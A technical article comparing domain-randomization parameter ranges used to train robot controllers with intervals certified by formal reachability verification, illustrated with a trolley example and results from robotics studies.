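# Domain randomization ranges and formally verified parameter intervals for learned controllers

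## Two kinds of parameter range and what each one claims

Domain randomization trains a controller in a simulator that repeatedly draws new values for quantities nobody knows exactly, such as a robot's mass, the friction in its joints or the delay between a command and its effect. The controller has to cope with all of these values. Formal verification starts from a finished controller. Given a mathematical model of the machine and an interval for each uncertain quantity, a verification tool tries to prove that no combination of values inside those intervals leads to a forbidden state. An entry such as "mass, 0.8 to 1.2 kg" can appear in the table of ranges for either method, but after randomized training it means that the simulator drew masses from that range, while after verification it means that a proof covers every mass in it.

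Engineers train controllers in simulation because reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward, needs more trials than a physical machine can safely run. This creates the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine. The standard remedy is to randomize the simulator's parameters during training. Lee (2026), in the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lists what engineers commonly vary: mass, inertia and centre of mass, friction and contact, actuator strength and delay, sensor bias and noise, and outside disturbances. Lee expects randomization to help when the real system falls within or near the training variations, but offers no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. That may not be enough in driving, robotics or power systems,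 where Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that controllers need guarantees that empirical testing alone cannot give.

### Plant, policy and parameter vector

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and use the same word for the equations that model it. In discrete time a plant has the form

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t;\ \xi)$$

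where $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$ (positions and velocities, for instance), $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ is a disturbance from outside. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the parameter vector, the list of uncertain physical constants. The policy $\pi$ is the learned controller, a neural network that maps observations to control actions. If the policy observes the full state, then $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, and substituting this into the plant gives the closed loop, plant and policy running together:

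$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t;\ \xi)$$

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to suppress vibration in an automotive powertrain with backlash, a small gap that opens and closes between the driving and driven parts. Their $\xi$ contains six numbers: two masses, three damping coefficients and the length of the gap. Each ranges from 50% below its nominal value to 50% above it, so the six intervals form a six-dimensional box with 64 corners. $\Xi$ denotes such a box, the set of possible parameter vectors. At the start of each training episode (one simulated run), the simulator draws one $\xi$ from the box and holds it constant throughout.

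The parameters $\xi$ appear in $f$ but are not an input to $\pi$. The powertrain policy, for example, receives the reference signal, the tracking error and similar quantities, but not the masses. One policy therefore has to work for every plant in the box, and sometimes no policy of the chosen kind can. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. A fixed gain $u_t = k x_t$ multiplies the state by $a + k$ at each step, so the state decays to zero only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1. This requires $k$ to be between −2.1 and −0.1 when $a = 1.1$ and between 0.1 and 2.1 when $a = -1.1$, so no fixed gain stabilizes both plants. The controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state, stabilizes both. Whether a desirable property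 can hold over a whole range therefore depends on the form of the policy as well as the width of the range.

### Three claims about one policy

An engineer might claim that a trained policy does well on average over a parameter box $\Xi$, that it rarely fails there, or that it never fails there. People use different methods to support each of these claims.

The average claim concerns the return $J(\pi, \xi)$, the expected sum of rewards over one episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. If $p$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws parameter vectors and $J_0$ is the level that counts as good, the claim reads

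$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, \xi)\,] \ \ge\ J_0$$

Domain randomization optimizes the left-hand side, which Yonezawa and colleagues write as the average return over a family of simulated plants. Control theorists tend to state it as a cost to minimize. For example, *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) looks for the single feedback controller with the lowest average cost across uncertain linear systems. According to Fujinami and colleagues, robust control theorists studied the idea before it was called domain randomization, under the names "stochastic robust control" or "average robust control".

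Whether a good average can include plants that the controller fails to stabilize depends on the cost. In the linear setting of Fujinami and colleagues, the cost runs over an infinite horizon, and an unstable plant makes it infinite. A finite mean therefore implies that the controller stabilizes every sampled plant, but not that it stabilizes plants outside the sample. Robot training seldom has this property. The powertrain episodes last 667 steps of 6 milliseconds, about four seconds, and a plant that shakes badly for that long lowers the average reward by a finite amount, which good results on other plants can offset.

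The other two claims need a definition of failure. The safety margin $g(\xi)$ is the smallest distance to a safety violation along a trajectory of the closed loop with parameter vector $\xi$, and it is negative if a violation occurs. If starting states and disturbances also vary, $g(\xi)$ is the smallest margin over all the permitted ones. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this margin, the "robustness" function of signal temporal logic, which is a language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. The function measures how far a trajectory satisfies or violates a requirement. A margin is more informative than a pass or fail result, since a run that clears an obstacle by a millimetre and a run that clears it by a metre both pass.

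The probability claim puts a ceiling $\varepsilon$ on the violation probability, the chance that a parameter vector drawn from $p$ makes the controller fail:

$$\Pr_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,g(\xi) < 0\,] \ \le\ \varepsilon$$

Statistical testing supports this claim. The engineer freezes the policy, draws fresh parameter vectors, runs the closed loop on each and counts the failures. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) defines the probability of violation relative to a given probability measure, and qualifies any conclusion from samples with an accuracy, which corresponds to $\varepsilon$, and a confidence parameter, which allows for an unlucky sample. The distribution is part of the claim, because a policy that fails only on heavy robots has a higher violation probability when heavy robots are common in $p$ than when they are rare, even if the policy and the box stay the same.

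The worst-case claim has no distribution in it:

$$g(\xi) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every } \xi \in \Xi$$

A claim verified over a parameter box must hold for every value in the box, so a single bad value makes it false, however unlikely that value is. Reachability tools prove such claims by bounding the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from the permitted starting states and parameter values. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) gives the test: the last reachable set must lie inside the goal, and none of the sets along the way may touch a forbidden region. Computing the exact reachable set is impractical when the controller is a neural network, so the tool computes an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one and usually larger. If the larger set avoids the forbidden region, the true set does too. Simulated trajectories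 err in the opposite direction because a sample can miss states the system can reach (Everett, 2021).

The over-approximation also explains why a verifier has three possible answers. The tool that Li and colleagues describe tries to show that a function $F$ is positive at every point of a box, and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the bounds were too loose or the time ran out, so the controller may still be safe. Falsification, an optimizing search for a parameter value or disturbance that makes the controller fail, finds bugs well, but an empty search is weaker than "verified" because, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, it guarantees nothing.

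A training range is the set of parameter values from which domain randomization draws, and it comes with a distribution. Somebody chooses it before training, based on measurements or judgment. A certified interval is a set of parameter values for which a verifier has proved, under a stated model, that the closed loop has a stated property at every value in the set. "Interval" here also covers a box with several dimensions. An engineer can propose an interval, but it becomes certified only if the proof succeeds.

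The worst-case claim is the strongest of the three for safety, because if it holds on $\Xi$, the violation probability is zero for every distribution on $\Xi$. It does not imply a high return, since a robot that never moves may satisfy it, and it does not cover parameters outside $\Xi$. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) argues on similar grounds that a worst-case design still carries risk and can even be riskier than a probabilistic one, partly because accepting a small probability of violation often lets an engineer widen the allowed uncertainty considerably. If the true parameters may well lie outside the narrow box that a verifier can handle, a 99% claim over a wide range could be more useful than a proof over a small one. This is a fair argument about where to direct limited effort, but the two claims still guarantee different things.

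The literature on randomization sometimes treats good average performance over a range as if it guaranteed good performance at every point in it. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) says that if the randomized set covers the target's true dynamics, the policy will be able to perform there. This is a reasonable hope, and it is why engineers randomize, but it doesn't follow from the training, which raised average performance over the set and may still have left the policy performing poorly under the target's particular dynamics.

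### A trolley of uncertain mass

A very small plant is enough to show the hole. A trolley rolls along a straight track at speed $v$. Its mass $m$ is uncertain and lies between 0.8 and 1.2 kg, so $\xi$ is the single number $m$ and $\Xi$ is the interval [0.8, 1.2]. The controller brakes with a force proportional to the speed, $u = -kv$ with $k = 2$, and acts every 0.1 seconds. Over one time step the speed changes by the force divided by the mass, times 0.1, which gives

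$$v_{\text{next}} = v + 0.1 \cdot \frac{-2v}{m} = \left(1 - \frac{0.2}{m}\right) v$$

The bracket is the braking factor, the share of its speed that the trolley keeps from one step to the next. It is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 for the lightest trolley and 1 − 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.833 for the heaviest. The factor increases with $m$, so these two values bound it for every mass in the interval. This proves the worst-case claim that a trolley starting at 1 m/s slows to between 0.056 and 0.162 m/s after ten steps for any of these masses.

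A barrier now stands 0.59 m ahead of the trolley, which again starts at 1 m/s. Over all the steps, the trolley travels $m/2$ metres, which is 0.40 m if it is light and 0.60 m if it is heavy, so the safety margin is $g(m) = 0.59 - m/2$. If the simulator draws masses uniformly from the interval and the return is the distance left at the end, the average return is 0.09 m. Yet the trolley hits the barrier if its mass exceeds 1.18 kg, which happens in 5% of draws. The probability claim therefore holds for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but the worst-case claim is false because the margin at 1.2 kg is −0.01 m. A real trolley of 1.19 kg would hit the barrier even though its mass is within the training range. For this requirement, the largest part of the training range [0.8, 1.2] that could be certified is [0.8, 1.18].

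Using the gain $k = 2$ in place of a neural network makes verification easier. With a linear gain, the worst mass is at an end of the interval, and a simple formula is enough to find it. Even the small powertrain network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, has no such formula. The worst parameter value may lie anywhere in the box, so a tool has to bound the closed loop over the whole box.

On the powertrain, measured results differed between the average and the extremes. Yonezawa and colleagues compared the tracking error of a policy trained by domain randomization alone with that of a conventional controller designed for the nominal plant. They tested both on 100 random plants and then at 256 corners, the extreme combinations of the six physical parameters and two levels of the reference signal.

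| Controller | Mean error, random plants | Mean error, corners |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, nominal design | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Domain randomization alone | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 1.09 |

The conventional controller has the lowest error on random plants and the highest at the corners, so the best controller depends on which kind of plant the engineer cares about. The corner test is harder than random draws, but it doesn't establish worst-case error either, because its figures are means over the corners and it includes no runs between them.

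The two kinds of range raise three questions. Can a verifier certify a controller over the same ranges that an engineer used to train it? Does robustness to random draws imply worst-case robustness, or come close enough to be useful? How do the two ranges differ in practice, first in simulation and then on a real machine, whose parameters were not drawn from any distribution?

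## How training ranges are chosen

Domain randomization adds one step to ordinary reinforcement learning. Before training, the engineer fixes a distribution $p_\phi$ over parameter vectors, where $\phi$ stands for the numbers that describe the distribution, such as the two ends of each range. Training then repeats a loop:

1. Draw a parameter vector $\xi$ from $p_\phi$ and load it into the simulator.
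2. Keep $\xi$ constant and run the current policy for one episode, recording the states, actions and rewards.
3. Do the same for many other draws, usually in parallel.
4. Change the policy's weights in the direction that raises the average return over the recorded episodes, and start again.

The loop looks for the policy with the highest average of the return $J(\pi, \xi)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\,[\,J(\pi, \xi)\,]$$

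The maximization is over $\pi$ alone. In this basic form, the loop takes $\phi$ as an input and does not check or correct it, so the range has to be set outside the loop.

Studies differ in how often they redraw randomized parameters. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, kept each set of values for ten episodes while training a quadrotor to balance a pendulum. Yan, Egle and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision*, redrew a walking robot's masses once per episode and its motor delay at every control step. A policy with memory can infer a constant delay from the robot's recent motion, but it can't predict one that changes randomly at each step. The same range, such as "delay, 2 to 4 ms", can therefore describe two different training problems and two different properties to verify, depending on how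 often the delay is redrawn.

### Ranges set by hand

The simplest way to choose ranges is by judgment. Yan and colleagues lacked detailed data on the actuators of some of their robots, so they randomized at the joint level and chose ranges to cover the variation the actuators could plausibly cause. For example, they varied body mass from 20% below its nominal value to 50% above.

Engineers sometimes revise the ranges after watching the robot. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a policy held the ankles of a Unitree G1 humanoid too stiffly on its first hardware runs, so the team added rough terrain to the simulation. They randomized joint friction for another robot, Atlas, because its ankle linkage tended to stick. They introduced the rough terrain only after the midpoint of the first training phase so that the policy would first learn the style of the human motion data on flat ground.

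The engineer has no formal stopping rule and stops adjusting the range when the robot behaves acceptably. The resulting range may not estimate any real quantity. The rough terrain for the G1, for example, was meant to expose the policy to more ankle angles and impacts, not to represent a particular floor.

### Ranges built on measurements

Lee's lecture notes recommend identifying the system first and randomizing what remains uncertain. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues took this approach in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025). They recorded 36 minutes of an expert driving a one-eighth-scale race car, sampled 100 times a second. They then fitted the parameters of a simulated car so that its predicted trajectories matched the recorded ones as closely as possible over stretches of 85 samples. During training they multiplied each randomized parameter by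 a random factor with mean 1 and spread $\sigma$, and they tried $\sigma$ = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) used linear regression on manual flight data to estimate the parameters of two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They then multiplied the estimates by factors drawn uniformly from $1-p$ to $1+p$, with $p$ set to 0, 10, 20 and 30%.

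Both studies use data to set the centre of the range but not its width. The 10% margin is a round number that the experimenters tried, not the error of the regression. To base the margin on knowledge of the plant, they would have to find out how far off the estimates could be, for instance by repeating the identification on new recordings and measuring the scatter. The racing study uses a bell-shaped distribution, which has no endpoints, so anyone who wants to verify the policy over "the training range" first has to decide where to cut it off. With $\sigma$ = 0.02, about 95% of draws lie within 4% of the measured value.

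Offline domain randomization takes the width from recorded data as well. In the form that Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, the engineer logs transitions on the real machine, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and chooses the distribution under which the log is most likely:

$$\phi^\star = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\big[\,P_\xi(s' \mid s, a)\,\big]$$

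Here $P_\xi(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of the observed next state in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $p_\phi$ is a normal distribution whose mean and covariance the method finds. The DROPO algorithm works this way. Two related methods use the log differently. DROID looks for parameters that reproduce a single human demonstration, and BayesSim trains a model that predicts a distribution over the parameters from the recorded runs.

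The search ends where the likelihood is highest. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, the fitted mean approaches the true parameter vector and the fitted spread shrinks to zero. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the simulator matches the real machine at some parameter setting and that the data can distinguish this setting from all others. With plenty of data, the method therefore leaves almost no randomization, which is sensible if the simulator is right. If the simulator omits some effect, such as flex in the frame, the theorem no longer applies.

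The fitted spread measures how much the parameters would have to vary from one moment to the next to explain the log, because the formula averages over $\xi$ separately for each transition. It is not an error bar on a quantity like the robot's mass, which is constant but which the engineer doesn't know exactly. A short log can produce a very narrow fit while the mass remains poorly known, because a few transitions are easy to explain.

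### Ranges tuned for performance on the target

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, argued that since the aim is a policy that works on the real system, the engineer should optimize the distribution for exactly that. Their scheme has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy $\pi_\phi$ on $p_\phi$ as usual. The outer loop runs that policy on the target and changes $\phi$ to raise its return there:

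$$\max_{\phi}\ J(\pi_\phi,\ \xi_{\text{real}})$$

The outer loop used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of candidates, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them. Compared with untuned default distributions, the tuned ones raised the return by an average of 102% for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. The smallest gains over five repetitions were 28% and 19%. However, the "real" system was a second physics simulator, and the paper leaves tests on robots to future work. On hardware, every candidate would require a full training run and a set of real trials, so the budget would probably determine when the search stops.

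The outer loop scores a distribution only by how well the resulting policy performs. If training with masses higher than the real robot's produces a steadier gait, the search will select those masses. The engineer gets good evidence of how one policy performs on one machine, but little evidence about the machine's parameters.

### Ranges that widen while the policy succeeds

Other methods need no data from the real machine. One is automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). According to *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm tests the policy with one parameter at a time set to the edge of its current range, and widens that range if the policy succeeds. In the original version, about half the training time went into these edge cases.

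OpenAI compared one policy trained on hand-set ranges with three trained on automatically set ranges, testing each in ten trials on the real robot hand. It reported the width of the automatic ranges as entropy per parameter. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, so doubling the width of a range adds about 0.69 to that parameter's entropy.

DORAEMON, the method that Tiboni and colleagues propose, makes entropy the objective:

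$$\max_{\pi,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[\text{success} \mid \pi, \phi] \ \ge\ \alpha$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ is a success rate that the engineer chooses, along with a rule for what counts as success. In practice the algorithm alternates between training the policy and widening the distribution a little, with a cap on how far the distribution may move in one update. To predict the success rate under a wider candidate distribution, it reuses the $K$ episodes it has just trained on and weights each by how much more likely its parameters are under the candidate:

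$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\ \mathbb{1}[\text{episode } k \text{ succeeded}]$$

This avoids extra simulation, but the estimate can be too optimistic. When the success rate turns out to be below $\alpha$, the algorithm backtracks to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success, a step that Tiboni and colleagues found crucial for recovering performance. Widening stops when the policy can no longer maintain the required success rate, or when the distribution has become uniform over outer limits set in advance.

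*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni, 2025) applied DORAEMON to a high-power laser. The policy adjusts settings that compress the laser pulse, and the uncertain parameter is the B-integral, $B$, which measures a distortion that the amplifier adds to the pulse. People who know the laser estimate $B$ at about 2, so the hand-chosen range was uniform from 1.5 to 2.5, which allows for a 25% error. For DORAEMON, an episode succeeded if the final pulse reached 65% of the highest intensity physically possible, and the range could grow as long as more than half the episodes succeeded. The range grew to a uniform distribution from 1 to 3.5 within the first few of 20 updates and then stayed there.

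That distribution was the widest available to the algorithm, so the success condition never limited the range. The experimenters set the outer limits of 1 and 3.5, and the run showed only that the policy could meet a lenient standard up to those limits.

The wider range made little difference in the tests, which were also simulated. At $B$ = 2.87, outside the hand-set range, both policies averaged 79.3% of the ideal intensity. DORAEMON's policy succeeded, meaning it exceeded 80%, in four of ten episodes, and the other policy in two. At $B$ = 1.68, inside both ranges, the worst of ten episodes reached 76% with DORAEMON and 87% with the hand-set range. Capuano and colleagues conclude that DORAEMON copes better with strong distortion, but ten episodes are weak evidence, and some of their numbers conflict. For a simpler policy trained on a range of 1 to 3, they report a 50% success rate at $B$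 = 1.68, but its lowest intensity over ten episodes is 83%, so all ten should count as successes.

### Knowledge of the plant or ability of the policy

| Method | Input | The range stops where | What its width reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Experience, behaviour on hardware | The engineer is satisfied | Judgment |
| Identification plus margin | Measurements, a chosen percentage | The margin ends | Plant for the centre, usually trial and error for the width |
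| Offline fit | Logged transitions | The likelihood peaks | Plant, as far as the simulator is right |
| Outer-loop tuning | Return on the target | The return stops rising or the budget ends | Performance of the resulting policy |
| Automatic widening | Success in simulation | Success falls too low or a preset limit intervenes | What the policy can learn |

A safety argument for a real machine over a parameter range must show that the machine's parameters lie in the range and that the policy is safe throughout it. Only measurements of the machine can support the first claim. A range widened until the policy begins to fail is not evidence for that claim, because it is set without measuring the machine and would be the same for a heavy robot as for a light one.

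The trolley from the previous section shows how far the two can come apart. With its fixed gain, it stops before the barrier if its mass is at most 1.18 kg. Suppose an automatic rule keeps the lower end of a uniform range at 0.8 kg and raises the upper end as long as at least half the draws succeed. It stops at 1.56 kg, because the safe masses then make up 0.38 kg of a range 0.76 kg wide. The rule has nearly doubled the original range of 0.8 to 1.2 kg. The set of safe masses hasn't changed at all, and whether the real trolley weighs 1.1 or 1.7 kg is as unclear as before. (In actual training the policy would also improve as the range grew, so the safe set could grow too.)

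There is still a good argument for automatic widening. Tiboni and colleagues assume that nobody knows the real parameters, so a policy that handles the widest possible range has the best chance of handling the true values. This is a reasonable way to train, but calculating that chance, or producing a proof that covers the real machine, requires finding out where the machine's parameters can lie.

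### The price of a wide range

Wider ranges have drawbacks, so the method used to choose them matters. Czechmanowski and colleagues measured these drawbacks on the race car. They randomized either the friction between tyres and track alone or all the parameters of the car model, including mass, inertia and weight distribution, and tested each setting over 20 laps. They measured safety by adding up how far and for how long the car strayed off the track.

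When Czechmanowski and colleagues randomized only friction, more randomization led to slower laps but less straying. Randomizing everything led to slower laps and more straying than randomizing friction alone. They chose to randomize only friction, with $\sigma$ = 0.02, the smallest non-zero setting. On the real track, that policy averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, against 5.94 for an expert human driver. A policy trained without a model of the lag in the motor and steering averaged 6.79 seconds, a full second slower than the chosen policy. They conclude that randomization can't fully make up for an inaccurate model.

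They attribute the slower laps to the policy's lack of memory. Without it, the policy can't identify which car it is driving, so it has to drive cautiously enough for all of them. This is plausible, but the quadcopter study gives some reason for doubt. Ferede and colleagues tried giving their policy past states, past actions and even the true parameters, and found no clear improvement in simulation. They call this unexpected and suggest that longer training might change it.

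The quadcopter study also has the clearest figures on range width. The table gives results for the 3-inch drone, which each policy flew three times, for 12 seconds each. The "general" policy trained on a much wider range, meant to cover both drones.

| Training range | Simulated reward | Simulated crashes | Real reward, mean of three | Gates passed in each real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 78.6 | 0.6% | 8.1 | 5, 5, 7 |
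| ±10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 59.7 | 39, 39, 38 |
| ±20% | 69.0 | 0% | 55.6 | 36, 35, 35 |
| ±30% | 60.0 | 0% | 53.6 | 37, 37, 37 |
| General | 64.7 | 5.4% | 49.3 | 31, 31, 31 |

Widening the randomization range from ±10% to ±30% lowered the reward by 23% in simulation and by 10% in flight. Training with no randomization instead of ±10% eliminated almost all of the reward in flight, even though the resulting policy had the highest reward in simulation. Simulated reward on the nominal drone is therefore a poor guide to how wide the range should be.

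Training can exclude some combinations of parameters even when each value is within its listed range. To train the general policy, Ferede and colleagues drew one shared value for the four coefficients that link the propellers to the drone's roll, then let each coefficient differ from it by up to 50, so no two could be more than 100 apart. The 3-inch drone's measured coefficients include 479 and 650, which are each within range but 171 apart, so that combination never came up in training. The 5-inch drone's measured values do fit the scheme, and the general policy crashed in only 1.2% of its simulated runs. The study doesn't test whether this explains the difference in crash rates between the two drones.

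Legged robots show a similar pattern, with the best width somewhere in the middle. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow set, 0.20 m/s with the middle set and 0.27 m/s with the wide set, while the errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The right width can depend on which part of the task matters most.

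The measured performance loss from randomization depends on the test. Haridevan and colleagues varied mass, inertia and motor response by ±10%. The randomized policy earned less reward during training than one trained on fixed values (398 against 428), but more over 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters (643 against 440). A test on the nominal plant alone would not have shown that benefit. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested without randomization survived 95% of one set of simulated runs, about as many as two policies trained with randomization (91% and 94%). On the real bicycle, however, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations, and the bicycle fell immediately.

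## How a verifier certifies an interval of plant parameters

Randomized training runs the closed loop for one parameter vector at a time. A reachability tool runs it for a whole set of states and parameter vectors at once. Given a finished policy, a set of starting states and an interval for each uncertain constant, the tool repeats three operations for every control period:

1. Bound the actions that the policy can output anywhere in the current set of states.
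2. Pass that set through the plant equations, together with those actions and all the permitted parameter values.
3. Compare the new set with the forbidden region, then start again from the new set, until the end of the horizon.

The first two operations over-approximate, so a run that never touches the forbidden region proves that the policy is safe up to the horizon for every parameter vector in the box.

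### Bounding the policy's output

A neural network alternates weighted sums, which are easy to bound, with a nonlinear activation function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. CROWN, a bounding method that several current tools build on, encloses the activation function at each neuron between two straight lines.

Smaller input sets give tighter bounds. For example, a neuron might receive $z = v - 1$ and output $\max(0, z)$, where the speed $v$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Then $z$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and the output lies between the line 0 and the line $0.5\,(z + 0.1)$, which joins the output values at the two ends. At $v = 1$ the upper line gives 0.05, although the neuron outputs 0. If the tool covers only speeds from 1.0 to 1.1, this error disappears, because $z$ is never negative there and the output is already a straight line.

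CROWN combines the lines of all the neurons into two linear functions that enclose the whole network. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use them in the form

$$\underline{A}\,x + \underline{b} \ \le\ \pi(x) \ \le\ \overline{A}\,x + \overline{b}$$

which holds for every state $x$ in the current set. CROWN builds these functions backwards, from the output layer to the input. According to Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, a forward pass has to choose the lines at each layer independently, so the errors accumulate. The backward pass takes the later layers into account and often gives much tighter bounds for a moderate extra cost.

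The bounds could also be two numbers, the smallest and largest action over the set. Linear functions are more useful because they record how the action depends on the state, which the verifier needs for the plant step.

### Passing a set through the plant equations

The trolley from the first section shows what happens without it. Its speed now lies anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s and its mass between 0.8 and 1.2 kg. The next speed is

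$$v_{\text{next}} = v - \frac{0.2\,v}{m}$$

Interval arithmetic evaluates such a formula with ranges in place of numbers. The product $0.2\,v$ ranges from 0.18 to 0.22. Dividing by the mass gives a range from 0.18/1.2 = 0.15 to 0.22/0.8 = 0.275. Subtracting this from the speed gives a range from 0.9 − 0.275 = 0.625 to 1.1 − 0.15 = 0.95.

The true set of next speeds is narrower, from 0.675 to 0.917 m/s. Interval arithmetic overestimates it because it treats the two occurrences of $v$ in the formula as unrelated quantities. Its lower bound of 0.625 m/s would require a trolley moving at 0.9 m/s to brake as hard as one moving at 1.1 m/s. The same overestimate occurs when a network verifier gives only the range of the braking force, 1.8 to 2.2 newtons, and a separate tool handles the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that directly combining the two kinds of tool can produce needlessly large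 reachable sets.

Sometimes rewriting the formula solves the problem. The expression $v\,(1 - 0.2/m)$ contains each variable once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range, 0.675 to 0.917. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives another example. For $x$ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 4 for $(x+1)^2$, but −1 to 4 for the equivalent expression $x^2 + 2x + 1$.

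The equations of a quadrotor contain the same angles and speeds many times over, and no rewriting removes all the repetitions. Many tools therefore use Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus a small error interval. For the trolley, write $v = 1 + 0.1a$ and $m = 1 + 0.2b$, where $a$ and $b$ each range from −1 to 1. A first-order Taylor model of the next speed is

$$v_{\text{next}} \in 0.8 + 0.08\,a + 0.04\,b + [-0.015,\ 0.004]$$

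The error interval covers the curvature of $1/m$ and the product of $a$ and $b$. Over all values of $a$ and $b$, the model gives speeds from 0.665 to 0.924, much closer to the true set than 0.625 to 0.95. The model still contains $b$, so the next step can account for light trolleys having slowed more than heavy ones.

Most plants move in continuous time, so a tool also has to bound what happens between control actions. Shen and Chou describe the usual method over a short time step. The tool puts a rough polynomial for the trajectory into the equations of motion, integrates to get a better one, and repeats this a few times. It then guesses an error interval and runs the calculation again with the error included. If the new error fits inside the guess, the bound is valid for the whole time step. If not, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

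### A constant parameter or a changing one

Step 2 of the loop has to include the parameter vector, and engineers have two ways to write it into the model. One is to treat $\xi$ as part of the state, with an equation that keeps it constant:

$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t, \qquad \xi_0 \in \Xi$$

In continuous time, the derivative of $\xi$ is zero. A proof then covers every trajectory on which the parameters stay constant at some value in $\Xi$. This matches randomization that draws one parameter vector per episode.

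The other way is to treat $\xi$ as a disturbance that can take any value in $\Xi$ at any moment. Jafarpour and colleagues treat their disturbance $w$ this way, as an arbitrary signal within given bounds. The proof then covers both constant values and changing ones, such as a motor delay that a simulator redraws at every step.

Treating the parameter as a disturbance that can vary over time gives a stronger proof, but it can make a true claim about constant parameters unprovable. For example, a playground swing with some friction comes to rest at any constant length, and never goes higher than its starting point. A rider can make it go higher by standing up and crouching at the right moments, which changes the effective length. A counterexample with a varying length therefore doesn't disprove the claim for swings of constant length.

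A tool that stores its sets as plain boxes gains nothing from the constant-parameter equation. A box pairs every speed with every mass, so a trolley in the computed set can slow as if it were light in one step and heavy in the next. The result therefore covers changing masses even when the equation holds the mass constant. A Taylor model avoids this by keeping $b$ in the formula.

### Splitting the box

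An engineer can also tighten the result by splitting the box into pieces, running the tool on each and taking the union of the outputs. The table shows the effect for the trolley over two steps, with interval arithmetic on $v - 0.2v/m$.

| Calculation | Speeds after one step | Speeds after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | 0.675 to 0.917 | 0.506 to 0.764 |
| One box | 0.625 to 0.950 | 0.388 to 0.846 |
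| Mass interval halved | 0.625 to 0.950 | 0.395 to 0.837 |
| Speed interval halved | 0.650 to 0.933 | 0.438 to 0.813 |
| Both halved | 0.650 to 0.933 | 0.445 to 0.803 |

Halving the mass interval doesn't help in the first step, because the extreme speeds come from the lightest and heaviest trolleys, which are still included after the split. It helps from the second step on, since each piece carries forward only the speeds that its own masses can produce. Halving the speed interval helps more here, because speed appears twice in the formula. With a single box, the set is 34% too wide after one step and 78% too wide after two, which illustrates a known limit of these methods over long horizons.

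Splitting the mass interval also helps when only some masses are safe. The trolley that starts at 1 m/s travels $m/2$ metres before stopping, and the barrier is 0.59 m away. Suppose an engineer cuts the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 kg into ten pieces of 0.04 kg. With tight enough bounds, a tool can prove the first nine safe, because the heaviest trolley in them weighs 1.16 kg and stops after 0.58 m. The tenth fails because a 1.2 kg trolley hits the barrier. Cutting that piece in half extends the certified interval to 1.18 kg. The engineer then has a certified interval and knows where the unsafe masses begin, whereas a single run over the whole range would only have failed.

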